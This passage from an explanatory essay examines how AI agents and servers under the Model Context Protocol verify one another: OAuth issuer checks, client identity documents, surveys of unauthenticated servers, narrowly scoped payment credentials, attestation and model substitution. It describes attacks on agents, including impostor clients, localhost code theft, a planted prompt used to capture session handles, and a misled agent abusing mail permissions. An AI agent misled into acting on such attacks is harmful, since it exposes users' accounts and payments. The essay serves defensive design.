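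In *SEP-2468*, the proposal behind the rule, Lauber (2026) also considered giving each authorization server its own return address at the host. A response that arrived at the wrong address would then reveal the mix-up. But a client identity document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server the client's users might meet. The IETF adds that an attacker may be able to get around separate addresses, and recommends them only when nothing else is available.

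The identity company WorkOS writes that many OAuth libraries still don't check the issuer by default, four years after the standard appeared. It adds that the check doesn't cover cases where software trades one token for another directly, without a browser, because that exchange doesn't produce the kind of response the check examines.

### Which host is asking?

The mail server also needs a way to verify the program that connects to it. When Nora signs in, the consent page shows the name of the program asking for access, and she bases her decision partly on that name. A Model Context Protocol blog post from August 2025 gives the example of a malicious program that calls itself Claude Desktop.

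Until recently, many authorization servers relied on open registration, formally called Dynamic Client Registration. A program sends its name and return address and receives an ID, but nothing ties the name to its owner. Open registration also creates a new ID for nearly every installation, so an administrator can end up with thousands of records for one application and no easy way to block or approve it.

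A client identity document replaces the registration with a file on the developer's own website, and the file's address serves as the program's ID. *SEP-991* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) has the authorization server fetch the file and confirm that it contains the same ID and lists the return address. The server can also apply its own policy about which domains it accepts. It asks Nora for consent only after these checks.

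This gives the mail server evidence for the second guarantee, control of a claimed name. A stranger can still write "Claude Desktop" in his file, but he has to host the file on a domain he controls, and the server can show that domain to Nora or refuse it.

The evidence is much weaker for desktop programs. They usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer" and that other programs on it can also use. A malicious program on Nora's computer could present the real application's document and collect the code. The server would fetch the genuine file, and Nora would see the right name. The attacker first has to get her to run the program, which is harder than getting her to click a link, although people did install the fake servers described earlier.

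Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes identity documents as the usual choice when host and server have no earlier relationship. If they have one, the host's developer can register with the server in advance. Open registration remains available for older systems, and under MCP's deprecation policy it will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after July 2026.

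### How many servers check their callers?

Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55 percent figure overstates how many expose something valuable. One exception was a company's customer database, which its operator had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

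*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers, or 91.8 percent, lacked OAuth, but some of these used fixed tokens or keys. The equivalent share in Zhou and colleagues' study is 69.55 percent. The two studies chose their servers differently, so the gap doesn't show that authentication got worse between May and August.

Fixed tokens don't always provide much protection either. *Exposed by Design* reports that many were predictable or empty. Across a pool of 640 servers, it also counted 687 tools that required no authentication and whose names and descriptions indicated that they could run commands on the server's computer. An open tool of that kind lets anyone who finds it take control of the computer, though leaving a forecast tool open may be sensible.

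Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a larger count by the company Censys, which found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in late April. That figure measures exposure, and some of those services may require authentication. Kale also reports that the US National Security Agency published guidance on MCP in May, in which it warned that adoption had outpaced the protocol's security model.

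A server that has OAuth may not use it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in open registration affected 96.6 percent of them, but the researchers had selected servers that offered open registration because they could test those without arranging access one at a time. The 119 are about 5 percent of the OAuth servers they found and may be worse than the rest. The study also came out before the July 2026 rules.

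These numbers measure how well servers verify their callers. They don't measure how often Nora's host would encounter an impostor server, since an impostor can require a login as easily as an honest server.

### What exactly did Nora permit?

An OAuth token is a simple delegation credential. It shows that a particular user allowed a particular program to do certain things, which OAuth lists as scopes. A scope usually describes a type of access, such as reading contacts or sending mail, and doesn't normally specify the recipient of a message or the size of a payment. The token can stop a program the user never approved, but it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem, because a misled agent can still do a great deal with permission to send mail.

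Permissions also tend to grow during a long task. If a host lacks a scope it needs, the server's refusal includes the missing scope and the host asks for a new token. Under MCP, the host should also request its earlier scopes again, so that it doesn't lose them and fail halfway through a job. But a host that reads Nora's calendar, then edits files, then sends mail may end up with a token for all three, even if its next step needs only one.

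For the hotel deposit, a safer credential would describe a single action:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | Nora's account | An invented approval |
| Who may use it | Her host's key | Use by someone who copies it |
| Who should accept it | The payment company | Use at another company |
| Payee and limit | The hotel's account, £180 | A different payee or a larger sum |
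| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | Use next month |
| One-time number | A random number | A second payment |

Nora would approve the details on a screen that the model can't write to, and her host would then create and sign this credential. The payment company could check every field with ordinary software, even if the credential arrived through the hotel's agent. It would also need to keep a list of used credential numbers until they expired. The remaining risk is that Nora approves the wrong hotel's account, so the host needs a second source for the account details.

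The July 2026 version of MCP makes the "who may use it" field more important. Servers no longer keep a session for each connection, so a server that needs to remember something can give the model a handle, a piece of text that the model sends back with later calls. Model Context Protocol presents this as an improvement over hidden session data, since the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. Kale warns that anyone who can read or insert text in the conversation might obtain a handle and use it. Both points are fair. The danger is greatest if the server accepts the handle alone as proof of permission, and much smaller if it also checks that the handle belongs to the account making the request.

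### Can a counterpart prove what it is running?

Even a perfect credential doesn't show which software will use it. Remote attestation is meant to provide evidence of that. A part of the system that the software's developer doesn't control, such as the operating system, signs a statement about the running program. Someone who trusts the signer can check the statement from another computer.

For MCP, the proposals so far mainly concern hosts. Carleton and Parecki mention Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity as possible answers to the `localhost` problem, but these aren't available everywhere. As a partial substitute, the developer's own service can authenticate the user and sign a short-lived statement for the application, though an attacker might still relay requests to that service and obtain a genuine statement. In August 2025, the MCP project described attestation by the operating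 system as the strongest protection, but left it as future work and had no prototype.

The same idea could apply to the hotel's agent, but the hotel would probably have to reveal a hash of its program and get a new statement after every update. As with tool definitions, a matching hash wouldn't show that the program was trustworthy. And if the program sends its work to a language model at another company, the statement doesn't cover that model.

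That leaves room for model substitution, in which an operator advertises one model and uses another, perhaps because it is cheaper. A client could send test questions and compare the answers with those of the advertised model. Suppose the operator substitutes a cheaper model for a random 10 percent of requests, and a test always detects the substitute when it meets it. The chance that *n* tests all miss is 0.9^*n*:

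| Number of tests | Chance of missing the substitution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 44 | 1% |

Real tests would do worse. A single model's answers vary, so one odd answer proves little, and an operator who recognizes the test questions can send them to the advertised model every time. Such tests can give Nora's host reason to be suspicious, but they can't establish which model will handle her booking.

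### Privacy, gatekeeping and multiple identities

Stronger identification can reduce users' privacy. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that an authorization server can already observe much of what users and clients do, and that naming the target of each token can make this tracking more precise. In the example above, the email company would learn that Nora uses a particular travel planner. Each time her host requested a new token, the company could infer that she was probably using the planner again.

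One reply is to identify people only where the action requires it, as in the forecast case. Another is to use a different key with each counterpart. The hotel could then recognize Nora's host on a second visit, but the hotel and the weather service couldn't tell by comparing keys that they had the same customer. Separate keys help less with a deposit, because the payment will usually identify her.

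Identity checks also give power to whoever decides which identities count. Client identity documents let a server accept every domain or only a short list. Carleton and Parecki see this control as an advantage, and a hospital has good reason to restrict which programs can reach its records. But if popular servers accept only the five best-known hosts, they will shut out a new host even though it can prove who made it.

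Their design is still more open than advance registration, which requires each developer to make arrangements with each server. Developers also need only a domain and one small file to take part. But a large server can still keep a short list of developers it admits. A published admission standard with a way to appeal would help more, though MCP leaves these policies to each operator.

A third difficulty is that one party can hold many identities, and each can be genuine in the sense that its key or domain belongs to its holder. The bulk agent registrations on Ethereum and the batches of fake GitHub accounts described earlier are examples. If Nora's host chose a hotel because 40 agents recommended it, all 40 might belong to the hotel's owner.

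The host can avoid some of this by counting only endorsements from parties Nora already knows, or from organizations whose legal identity someone has checked. Charging for each identity also discourages bulk registration, but it burdens a hobbyist more than a well-funded fraudster. The most effective rule, one identity per person or company, requires an organization that knows who everyone is, which would bring back both the loss of privacy and the gatekeeper. A weaker rule is enough for most purposes. For example, if Nora has paid her deposit, the hotel doesn't need to know that she has only one identity.

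### Identified but dishonest

The most basic objection is that a correctly identified agent may be dishonest, as when a genuine card contains false claims, or honest but under an attacker's control. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that breaking into a legitimate provider can be worse than setting up a false one, because the attacker inherits the trust others already place in that provider. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who only has to publish a server that the victim installs. Such a server could have a valid certificate, a stable key and an unchanged definition.

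Transparency logs and legal identities help somewhat because they make misconduct easier to trace and punish. They work best against companies with a reputation or assets to lose, but they work slowly. An attacker with a stolen key can act under a company's name until somebody notices the theft and revokes the key.

A quicker safeguard is to limit what any counterpart can do, even one that has passed every check. If an attacker takes over the hotel's real agent on the day Nora books, her host will confirm the agent's identity and find nothing wrong. But if the credential allows only one payment of £180 to the hotel's account, the attacker can't take more or send the money elsewhere. Nora might still arrive to find she has no room, and would then need the sixth guarantee, a company that has to refund her.
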